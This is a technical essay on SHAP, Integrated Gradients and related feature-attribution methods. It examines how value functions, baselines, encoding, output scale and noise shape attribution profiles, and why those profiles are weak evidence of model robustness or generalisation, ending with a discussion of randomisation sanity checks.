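# SHAP and Other Feature Attributions as Evidence about Model Robustness and Generalisation

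## What SHAP computes and what is inferred from it

Feature-attribution methods divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs, called features. If a model predicts that a patient has a 60 percent risk of death, a feature-attribution method assigns one share of that prediction to her age, another to her blood pressure, and so on. Each share is a number called an attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which has become one of the most popular of these methods.

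An attribution profile consists of the absolute attributions of all the features, usually divided by their sum. A profile is concentrated if a few features account for most of the total, and diffuse if the total is spread over many. Researchers often treat the profile's shape as evidence of other properties of the model, such as robustness to changed inputs or overfitting (fitting accidental patterns in the training sample). How strongly the shape supports these inferences depends on what the attributions measure, which is defined using game theory.

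### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed his rule in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Write $N$ for the set of $M$ players and $v(S)$ for what a subset $S$ of them wins on its own. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

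The difference on the right is what player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all possible joining orders.

With two features, the sum has two terms, each with weight one half. Suppose a model's average prediction is a 10 percent risk of death. Knowing only a patient's age raises it to 30 percent, knowing only her blood pressure raises it to 20 percent, and knowing both raises it to 60 percent. Age adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Blood pressure adds 10 or 30, so its Shapley value is 20. If the two effects were additive, the full prediction would be 40 percent. The other 20 points come from the combination of the two features, and the formula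 splits them evenly.

The two attributions sum to 50, which is the prediction minus the average prediction. This holds in general and goes by the name of efficiency (Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy):

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = v(\varnothing).$$

Attributions thus describe a departure from the average, and a prediction close to the average can still have large attributions of opposite sign. Lundberg and Lee also showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of this form, only Shapley values combine efficiency with two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a missing feature gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution does not fall. The theorem determines the attributions for a given $v$,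 but not which $v$ to use.

### Turning a prediction into a game

In SHAP, the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. The value function $v(S)$ represents the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Most trained models need a value for every input, so the value function must specify how to handle the unknown features. It usually takes their values from background data, a set of reference examples.

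A marginal value function fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

For an 80-year-old patient whose blood pressure is treated as unknown, the marginal value function combines the age of 80 with the blood pressure of each person in the background data, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. The conditional value function, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, averages only over the blood pressures that 80-year-olds tend to have. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two agree only when the features are independent. The name SHAP covers both because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function but approximated them by assuming independence, which gives the marginal one.

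The marginal and conditional rules can give very different attributions for the same prediction. Take the model $f(x) = 2x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, and suppose the two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. For an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the marginal attributions are 2 and 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.8 and the expected output to 1.6, so the attributions become 1.2 and 0.8. Both pairs sum to 2, but the conditional rule assigns 40% of that total to $x_2$.

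Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing using health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. The marginal SHAP values for body mass index were zero, but the conditional values were not, because body mass index correlates with features that the model uses. The marginal method has its own drawback, since it can pair a very large waist with a very low body mass index and so run the model on people who could not exist.

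Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. In a loan-default model, they reset each applicant's highest-attribution features to their average values, and the predicted odds of default fell much faster when marginal attributions guided the choice. This is nearly true by definition, because in a linear model the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what resetting the feature removes. In a second case, a search for causal genes, they simulated a drug response from 40 causal genes out of 1,000 and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the causal genes because they spread credit over the whole group. Asking what a particular model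 relies on is like the loan problem, so the marginal rule is the natural one for that question.

### Three ways to compute attributions

The Shapley formula runs over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for use with any model, evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression to the outputs, with one variable per feature to mark it as known or unknown. With one particular weighting the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. A subset of size $s$ gets the weight

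$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

so that nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most. Because KernelSHAP usually works from a sample, repeated runs give slightly different answers.

TreeSHAP avoids the sampling for decision trees and for sums of trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that passes down each tree and tracks what proportion of feature subsets of each size would end up in each leaf. For $M$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the running time grows as $TLD^2$ instead of $TLM2^M$. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that low-noise sampling estimates for their kidney-disease data, with 333 features, would have taken almost two days of processor time. TreeSHAP is exact for a given value function, but its software offers two, so a paper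 that reports only "TreeSHAP" leaves unclear which one it used. By default, when a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. The alternative treats features as independent and fills in the unknown ones from background data.

Integrated Gradients is a different method, for neural networks and other models with gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and add up the gradient for each feature along the way:

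$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, much as SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average, but the two methods can divide that sum differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and limits the output along the entire path. The Shapley calculation from the same baseline assigns one half to each feature. They call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". This is awkward for anyone who reads meaning into how concentrated the attributions are, because the two methods produce the most concentrated profile possible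 and the most even one for the same function and input.

### From single predictions to a global ranking

All of these methods explain one prediction at a time. To describe a model as a whole, researchers usually average the absolute attributions of each feature over $n$ examples,

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|,$$

and rank the features by the result. Dividing each $I_i$ by the sum of them all gives a global attribution profile. The absolute value keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling, at the price of losing their direction.

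Averaging also combines the size of an effect with how often it occurs. A feature that shifts the score of one patient in a hundred by 10 points gets the same average as a feature that shifts every patient's score by 0.1. In a mortality model built on 14,407 people, Lundberg and colleagues found that many medical measurements with a low global rank had very large effects for a few individuals, and they recommend plotting every person's attribution instead of a bar for the mean. Averaging can also hide how concentrated the attributions are. If ten patients' predictions each rest on a single, different feature, and the attributions are all the same size, every individual profile is fully concentrated but the averaged profile is flat across the ten features.

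### Stability, robustness, generalisation and shift

Writers on SHAP use words like "stable", "robust" and "generalisable" loosely, but one hospital model can illustrate important differences between them. Lundberg and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees to predict how long surgical procedures would take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures, with 2,185 features. They trained on the first year of data and treated the next three years as a simulated deployment.

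- **Generalisation gap:** the difference between a model's error on new data of the same kind and its error on the training data. The hospital model's error stepped up where the training period ended, as one would expect of a model that meets cases it has not already fitted.
- **Model robustness:** how well predictions hold up under a stated kind of change to the inputs. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data, and the overall error gave no sign of it. By that measure the model was robust to the swap, although the room 6 feature had begun to add to its error.
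- **Distribution shift:** a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. New technology and staffing changed how long ablations for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, took. A feature that recorded the disorder had lowered the model's error at first and ended up raising it.
- **Attribution stability:** how little the attributions change when the estimate, the input, the data sample or the training run changes. If the hospital retrained its model on a fresh sample of procedures and the same features came out on top in the same order, the attributions would be stable in this sense, whatever had happened to the errors.

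A model can return the same attributions after every retraining and make the same mistakes each time.

### The two-step inference

Inferring a model's performance from its SHAP profile takes two steps, first from the scores to what the model relies on, and then from that reliance to how the model will perform.

Inferring from attribution scores that a model relies on a feature requires the attributions to be faithful, meaning that they agree with what the model computes. Attributions can be unfaithful even when they are calculated exactly. For example, the mortality model was not given body mass index, but a reader who took its conditional attributions as a list of its inputs would have believed that it was.

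Inferring a model's performance from what it relies on requires facts that the attributions don't contain. The value function for a prediction uses the model, an input and some background data, but not the true outcome. If someone swapped the labels of the living and the dead in a test set, a good model's measured accuracy would collapse, but its attributions would not change. The hospital model did not change after its first year, so with the same background data, the same inputs would have received the same attributions at the end of the deployment as at the beginning, even though the atrial fibrillation feature went from reducing the model's error to increasing it. Lundberg and colleagues found the problem by applying SHAP to the model's loss, a measure of its error, which they could calculate only because they knew how long the procedures had really taken.

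A model's reliance on a feature can still be useful evidence when combined with other knowledge. A surgeon who knows that ablation practice is changing, and sees that a scheduling model relies on a record of atrial fibrillation, has good reason to expect problems, but much of that reason comes from knowing about the change in practice.

### SHAP as a reason to prefer a model

The inference is explicit in recent studies. In *Interpretable prediction of neonatal mortality and its key predictors using machine learning*, Bitew, Assabie and Tegegne (2026) predicted deaths in the first month of life from five rounds of Ethiopia's Demographic and Health Survey, with 40,680 births and 1,781 deaths. They compared eight kinds of classifier under three ways of handling the rarity of deaths, and chose among them primarily by "performance for the minority class and its SHAP interpretability". Their preferred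 model was LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees, trained with extra weight on the deaths. It correctly predicted 87.2 percent of deaths in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data is used in turn to test a model trained on the other four-fifths.

Bitew and colleagues write that the SHAP plots "ensure that weighted LightGBM is stable and robust for interpretability analysis". They later describe the nonlinear and threshold relationships that the model found as "further establishing the model's robustness as well as epidemiological validity". Yet in their methods section they define robustness as consistently high performance across strategies and stability as low variability across folds, neither of which involves SHAP. In the SHAP comparison, the chosen model's feature importances correlated at 0.995 with those of XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, trained without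 the extra weighting. This is good evidence that attributions are stable across two similar models fitted to the same survey data, but it is hardly evidence about the next survey. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge that mixing survey years across the folds may have made their results too optimistic, and they leave external validation to future work.

The interpretability criterion also put some candidates at a disadvantage before any profiles were compared. Bitew and colleagues confined their SHAP analysis to models trained without synthetic examples, because such examples could bias the SHAP values. In the single 80/20 split, LightGBM trained with synthetic examples correctly predicted slightly more of the deaths than the preferred version, 87.9 percent against 86.8. The preferred version did better in cross-validation, the study's main measure, so the choice is defensible on performance alone,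 and SHAP adds less support for it than the wording suggests.

Bianco, Calomino and colleagues (2026) rely more on the shape of the SHAP profile in *Similarity Gait Networks with XAI for Parkinson’s Disease Classification*, a pilot study that used body sensors to tell 51 people with Parkinson's disease from 53 healthy controls by their walking. Over thirty rounds of cross-validation, 132 features were needed to account for 95 percent of the total SHAP importance. Bianco and colleagues explain this diffuse profile by overlap among correlated measurements "rather than noise or subject-specific effects". They then kept the 13 features selected in at least 95 percent of the rounds, and describe this subset as "interpretable, stable, and generalizable".

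The overlap is plausible because a foot and its toes move together, but a model that had learned many weak chance patterns in a small sample might well produce a diffuse profile too. The repeated selection of the 13 features supports the word "stable", although any two training sets within one ten-fold partition share about eight-ninths of their participants. The word "generalizable" requires a different kind of evidence. The study reports an average AUC of 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across rounds. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random control, and 0.5 is chance. But that average comes from models that could keep anywhere from 25 to 100 features, not from a model built on the 13, and all the patients came from a single neurology institute.

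## Measuring how concentrated an attribution profile is

Several indices measure how concentrated a profile is. Most use the shares $p_1, \dots, p_d$ of the $d$ features, which sum to 1. The examples below use two profiles of a four-feature model, an uneven one, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and an even one, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

### The indices

The top-$k$ share is the total of the $k$ largest shares. With the shares sorted from largest to smallest, it is

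$$T_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}.$$

The uneven profile has a top-1 share of 0.7 and a top-2 share of 0.8, against 0.25 and 0.5 for the even one. Bianco and colleagues instead fixed the share at 95 percent of the total importance and looked for $k$, which was 132 gait features. The top-$k$ share is easy to explain, but it depends on the choice of $k$ and ignores how the remaining importance is divided.

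Entropy uses all the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and $\log_2 d$ when all $d$ features have equal shares. In the uneven profile, the share of 0.7 contributes 0.360 and each share of 0.1 contributes 0.332, so $H$ is about 1.36 bits. Bits are unintuitive for most people, so it helps to convert entropy into an effective number of features, $2^H$, the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. This number is 2.56 for the uneven profile and 4 for the even one.

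The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to attributions. With the shares sorted the other way, from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

For the uneven profile, the fractions on the right are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The weighted sum is 0.275, so $G = 1 - 0.55 = 0.45$. For the even profile, $G$ is 0.

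The last index is the ratio of the attributions' $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of their absolute values, to their $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute value. It equals one divided by the top-1 share.

| Index | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | Higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.70 | 0.25 | more concentrated |
| Entropy $H$, in bits | 1.36 | 2 | more diffuse |
| Effective number $2^H$ | 2.56 | 4 | more diffuse |
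| Gini index | 0.45 | 0 | more concentrated |
| $\ell_1 / \ell_\infty$ | 1.43 | 4 | more diffuse |

### Where the indices disagree

The Gini index depends on the number of features, including those with no attribution. Chalasani and colleagues write that a vector with a single nonzero entry scores 1.0, but their formula gives $1 - 1/d$ for $d$ features, which is 0.75 for four. Adding four columns that the model ignores to the uneven profile raises its Gini index from 0.45 to 0.725 but doesn't change the other indices in the table. The Gini index is therefore closer to measuring the fraction of available features that matter, while the effective number is closer to a count.

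Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, measure the opposite quality, evenness. They average the top-$k$ share over every $k$ and rescale the result:

$$E_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\Bigl[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} T_k\Bigr],$$

where $m$ is the number of attributions they include. This gives 0.4 for the uneven profile and 1 for the even one. When $m$ covers all the features, a little algebra shows that $E_1$ equals $1 - \frac{d}{d-1}G$, so it is the Gini index turned upside down and corrected for its maximum. The two groups nevertheless hope for opposite results. Chalasani and colleagues want a high Gini index because it allows a short explanation, and Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, likewise describe a high value as "more desirable" when they score explanations of language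 models. Melis and colleagues want evenness, because they suspect that a malware detector with an even profile is harder to fool.

Two indices can also rank the same pair of profiles differently. By top-1 share, (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) is more concentrated than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), but by effective number it is less concentrated (3.26 versus 2).

Top-1 share and entropy can disagree about concentration on real data. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict how dangerous people find a motorway scene from the motion of the vehicles, then tests whether its SHAP profile narrows as the perceived danger grows. Across 105 events, the top-1 share rose by a median of about one percentage point for each point of risk on a ten-point scale, and the paper reports a mild overall fall in entropy.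 However, entropy rose with risk in 16 of the 27 events in which the car had to react to hard braking, and in three of those 16 the top-1 share rose too.

Melis and colleagues' results contain a similar case. For one malicious app, $E_1$ was nearly the same under a standard nonlinear classifier (61 percent) and a linear classifier with a cap on its weights (63 percent), but their second measure, the norm ratio divided by $m$, doubled from 26 to 53 percent. The norm ratio depends only on the largest share, which was 1.89 percent under the nonlinear classifier and 0.93 percent under the linear one. Capping the weights limits the largest share almost by construction.

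### Duplicate features

Even with a single agreed index, concentration can change while every prediction stays the same. The clearest case is a dataset in which one feature, $x_2$, is an exact copy of another, $x_1$. Compare two models:

$$f(x) = 2x_1, \qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_2.$$

The two models make the same prediction for every example in the data. Suppose that both features average 0 and that the input to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so that both models output 2.

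Under the marginal value function, which fills in an unknown feature without regard to the known ones, $f$ gets attributions of 2 and 0, and $g$ gets 1 and 1. The effective number of features is therefore 1 for $f$ and 2 for $g$. The conditional value function takes into account that knowing either feature reveals the other, so the first feature to join raises the expected output from 0 to 2 and the second adds nothing. Each feature joins first in half of the orderings, so the attributions are 1 and 1 for both models.

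The conditional profile is the same for $f$ and $g$ because it uses the model's outputs only on inputs that occur in the data, where $f$ and $g$ are identical. Adding columns to the dataset can change the profile even if the model stays the same. If someone added eight more copies of $x_1$ without changing $f$, the conditional effective number of $f$ would rise from 2 to 10, while its marginal effective number would stay at 1.

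The marginal profile does distinguish the models, which behave differently when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. If a sensor fault set $x_1$ to 0 and left $x_2$ at 1, $f$ would output 0 and $g$ would output 1. But which model a researcher gets may depend on a minor choice in training. A penalty on the squared weights favours $g$, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. A lasso penalty on the absolute weights is the same for both models, and in practice it often keeps only one of the two features. Two teams could train models with the same accuracy on the same data and report marginal profiles at opposite extremes of concentration.

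Three papers from 2020 disagree about which attributions are right. Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* objects that the conditional rule can give credit to a feature the model does not use, as it does to $x_2$ in the case of $f$. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a causal argument. It defines an input's effect on the output as what would happen if someone set that input to a given value. Setting one input of a program does not change the others, so the paper favours the marginal rule. Chen and colleagues, as the previous section described, think the choice depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or about the data.

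The case for using the marginal rule to determine what a model relies on is convincing. But a concentrated marginal profile doesn't show that only a few measurements carry useful information. In the example, $f$ has the most concentrated profile possible, even though $x_2$ would have worked just as well.

### Encoding and grouping

Most models cannot use a category such as "cap colour" directly, so researchers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. In the mushroom dataset used by Chalasani and colleagues, 22 categorical features become 120 columns. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zero, a column that contains a 0 always gets an attribution of zero, so at most 22 of the 120 attributions can differ from zero. Even if all 22 features mattered equally, the Gini index would be $1 - 22/120$,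 or 0.82, over the columns, but 0 over the original features. Chalasani and colleagues recognised that even an ordinarily trained model can look sparse on such data, so they judge a training method mainly by how much it raises the Gini index compared with ordinary training on the same dataset.

SHAP with background data, by contrast, can also give attributions to the columns for colours that a mushroom does not have, because a 0 in those columns differs from the background average. As a result, one-hot encoding tends to spread a category's attribution over several columns.

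The natural remedy is to add the columns' attributions back together, but the result depends on the method. If a category's columns have attributions of 0.3 and −0.2, adding them and then taking the absolute value gives 0.1, while taking absolute values first gives 0.5. Chalasani and colleagues take absolute values first for their dataset-wide scores. A third method treats the whole group as one player in the Shapley calculation, which can give a different result. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when three yes-or-no features are all "yes", and all three are "no" in the baseline, each feature gets one third. Adding the attributions of the first two gives their group two thirds, but treating that group as a single player gives it one half.

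### The baseline

An attribution is always relative to a reference point, and changing that point can turn one of this section's two example profiles into the other. Suppose a model adds up its four inputs, so that it outputs 10 for the input (7, 1, 1, 1). With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 7, 1, 1 and 1, which is the uneven profile. With a baseline of (6, 0, 0, 0), they are 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets of attributions are exact, and the prediction is the same. SHAP values depend on the choice of background data in the same way, and for this model the background data affects them only through the average of each feature.

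Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, give an idea of the size of the effect in a trained network. They explained a classifier of photographed house numbers by asking why it chose one digit over another, using Integrated Gradients with different baselines:

- With an all-black image as the baseline, the average Gini index was 0.606.
- With the most similar training image of the other digit, it was 0.713.
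- With an artificial image, generated to look like the input but to fall in the other digit's class, it was 0.783.

The classifier was the same each time. Shih and colleagues consider sparser attributions better for this purpose because two similar digits should differ in only a few places. They also suspect that some of the black baseline's sparsity is accidental. A black pixel matches the baseline and gets no attribution, even if its blackness distinguishes a 0 from an 8.

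Shih and colleagues also list far lower Gini indices for other attribution methods, but some of these are hard to believe. Occlusion, for example, sets each pixel to its baseline value and records how much the output changes. For handwritten digits on a black background, most pixels already equal a black baseline, so most attributions must be zero and the Gini index must be above 0.5. The published value is 0.062. Perhaps the calculation differed between methods. Either way, the comparison between baselines for Integrated Gradients is safer evidence.

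### Probability or log-odds

Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and then convert it to a probability using an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A researcher can attribute either quantity. The predictions rank in the same order on both scales, but each feature's share of the total attribution differs.

Suppose one feature adds 6 to the log-odds and another adds 2. On the log-odds scale their shares are 0.75 and 0.25 whatever the baseline, but on the probability scale the shares depend on the baseline. With baseline log-odds of −4, a probability of about 2 percent, the Shapley shares are 0.90 and 0.10, because only the larger effect can move the prediction across the steep part of the logistic curve by itself. With a baseline of even odds, the shares are 0.62 and 0.38, because either feature alone pushes the probability most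 of the way to 1 and the extra strength of the first adds little.

Switching between log-odds and probabilities can thus make the profile more or less concentrated. This affects comparisons between different kinds of model, because SHAP's software by default explains most boosted-tree classifiers in log-odds and random forests in probabilities. Integrated Gradients does not have this problem on logistic regression. Chalasani and colleagues prove that for such one-layer models, each feature's share of the attribution equals its share of the change in log-odds, whether the output being explained is the log-odds or the probability.

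### Averaging over predictions

If four predictions each rest on a different single feature, with attributions of equal size, each individual profile has an effective number of 1, but their average is flat and has an effective number of 4. More generally, when a global profile comes from averaging absolute attributions, its entropy is never lower than the average entropy of the individual profiles, provided that this average weights each prediction by its total attribution. With the same weighting, the global profile's Gini index and top-$k$ share are never higher than the averages for the individual profiles.

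We can therefore measure a model's concentration in two ways, by averaging the attributions before computing the index or by computing the index for each prediction and then averaging. Chalasani et al. and Melis et al. both use the second method. A large gap between the two results suggests that the model uses different features for different cases, which neither result would show alone.

A global profile can also mislead in the other direction, by making a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people look important for everyone. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least \$50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.73, but were among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but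 were in the top three for 34 percent. All ten machine-learning developers they interviewed used the mean absolute ranking in their work. Seven later saw it next to three alternatives, and one said that these had "broadened my confidence intervals" about the importance of each feature.

### Estimation noise

Sampling error makes profiles look more diffuse than they are. Errors in an unused feature's attribution are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel in an average of the attributions but not in an average of their absolute values. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected absolute score of an unused feature is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, no matter how many predictions are averaged.

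Small errors add up when there are many features. Suppose a model uses two features, each with an attribution of 0.5, and ignores a hundred others, whose estimated attributions have a standard deviation of 0.01. The hundred unused features then have an expected total absolute attribution of about 0.8. The two features the model uses account for only 56 percent of the profile, and the effective number of features is about 23 instead of 2. Sampling four times as many feature subsets would halve the errors, but the effective number would still be about 11.

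Whether an unused feature gets an attribution of exactly zero depends on the algorithm. If the features in use interact, KernelSHAP's regression on sampled subsets can leave small nonzero coefficients on features that the model ignores. Under the marginal rule, an algorithm gives an unused feature exactly zero if it always compares a subset with and without the feature and fills in the unknown values from the same background example both times. Exact methods, such as TreeSHAP with the background-data option, also give it exactly zero.

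He and colleagues tested whether small attributions caused their result. They set attributions below various thresholds to zero, recomputed the shares and found that entropy still fell from the lowest to the highest levels of risk. This is good evidence that noise did not create the trend, but it does not show which threshold gives the right effective number.

### Comparing two models

These effects can be as large as the differences researchers want to explain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Chalasani and colleagues found that training a network to resist deliberately altered inputs raised its average Gini index by 0.081. Shih and colleagues, using a different network on the same photographs, raised the index by 0.074 just by replacing a black baseline with a similar training image. If two laboratories reported Gini indices for their own networks without mentioning the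 baseline, readers could infer very little about the networks from a gap of that size.

A fair comparison of two models needs the same input examples, the same features with the same encoding and grouping, and the same attribution method, value function and background data. Both models must be explained on the same output scale, and the same index must be computed at the same stage, either before or after averaging. If one model has more columns than the other, the effective number is better than the Gini index because unused columns don't change the effective number.

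A model with stronger interactions can have larger errors for the same number of samples, so matching the number of samples may not equalise the noise. A simple check is to add a column of random numbers that the attribution software treats as a feature but does not pass to the model. Under the marginal rule, the column's true attribution is zero, so its mean absolute score shows roughly how much of each model's profile is noise.

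Even when all these settings match, the marginal rule can give very different profiles to two models that make the same predictions if some features are duplicates or strongly correlated. Computing the conditional profiles as well helps to identify such cases. If two models differ in their marginal profiles but agree in their conditional ones, they may differ only in how they divide the same information among overlapping features.

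## Testing attribution methods by randomising models and removing features

Testing whether attributions are faithful is difficult because nobody knows the right attributions for a large trained model. Researchers can create cases with a known answer by planting a feature in the data, but many widely used tests don't require one. In these tests, researchers make a change that faithful attributions should reflect, such as scrambling the model's weights or deleting a feature, and check whether the attributions fit the outcome. Most of these tests come from image classification, where the features are pixels and researchers display the attributions as an image called a saliency map.

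### Randomising the model

If attributions describe what a model has learned, they should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on this idea.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. After each step, they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. Their measures included Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank by saliency, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps patch by patch.

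The other test randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it fitted more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A network trained on shuffled labels has only memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones.

The plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. They did change with shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a handwritten zero. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by those from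 Guided Backpropagation, also failed. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. When it kept them, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. When it used absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and one still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights.

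An attribution profile uses absolute values, so it can be concentrated on a few features even when the model's weights are random. Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, and randomising the weights changes the gradient but not the distance. Suppose a linear model has four random weights, all drawn from the same distribution, and the input is (7, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Averaged over many draws, the absolute attributions have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Models that have learned nothing therefore produce the uneven profile from the previous section. Marginal SHAP values for a linear model behave the same way, with the mean as the baseline.

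Shuffled labels therefore make a useful control. A researcher who finds a concentrated profile can retrain the model on shuffled labels and compute the profile again. If the new profile is just as concentrated, the concentration probably has little to do with what the model learned about the outcome. This control also works for boosted trees, which have no layers to randomise.

Later work tested SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues had not done. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, is sensitive to randomising the model's weights. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which proposes a Shapley-based method for images, reports that every method it compared passed a full randomisation test, though on a simple network with synthetic images.

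More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer test on a vision transformer. The maps changed a great deal, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, possibly in the wrong way.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

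An attribution map can also stay the same after the model is randomised even when the attribution method works correctly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so the correct maps for the two could look alike.

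To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit in half the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two photographs in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the second task it highlighted the relevant photograph. Their evidence is mostly example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to show that the earlier failure depended partly on the choice of images. The test is also less useful for choosing between methods, because Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass it on these tasks.

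Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems. One is that noise improves the score. The SSIM of two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method returned random numbers, the covariance would be about zero and so would the similarity. A useless method would therefore get an almost perfect score. The same reasoning suggests that KernelSHAP would look more sensitive to the model with few samples than with many.

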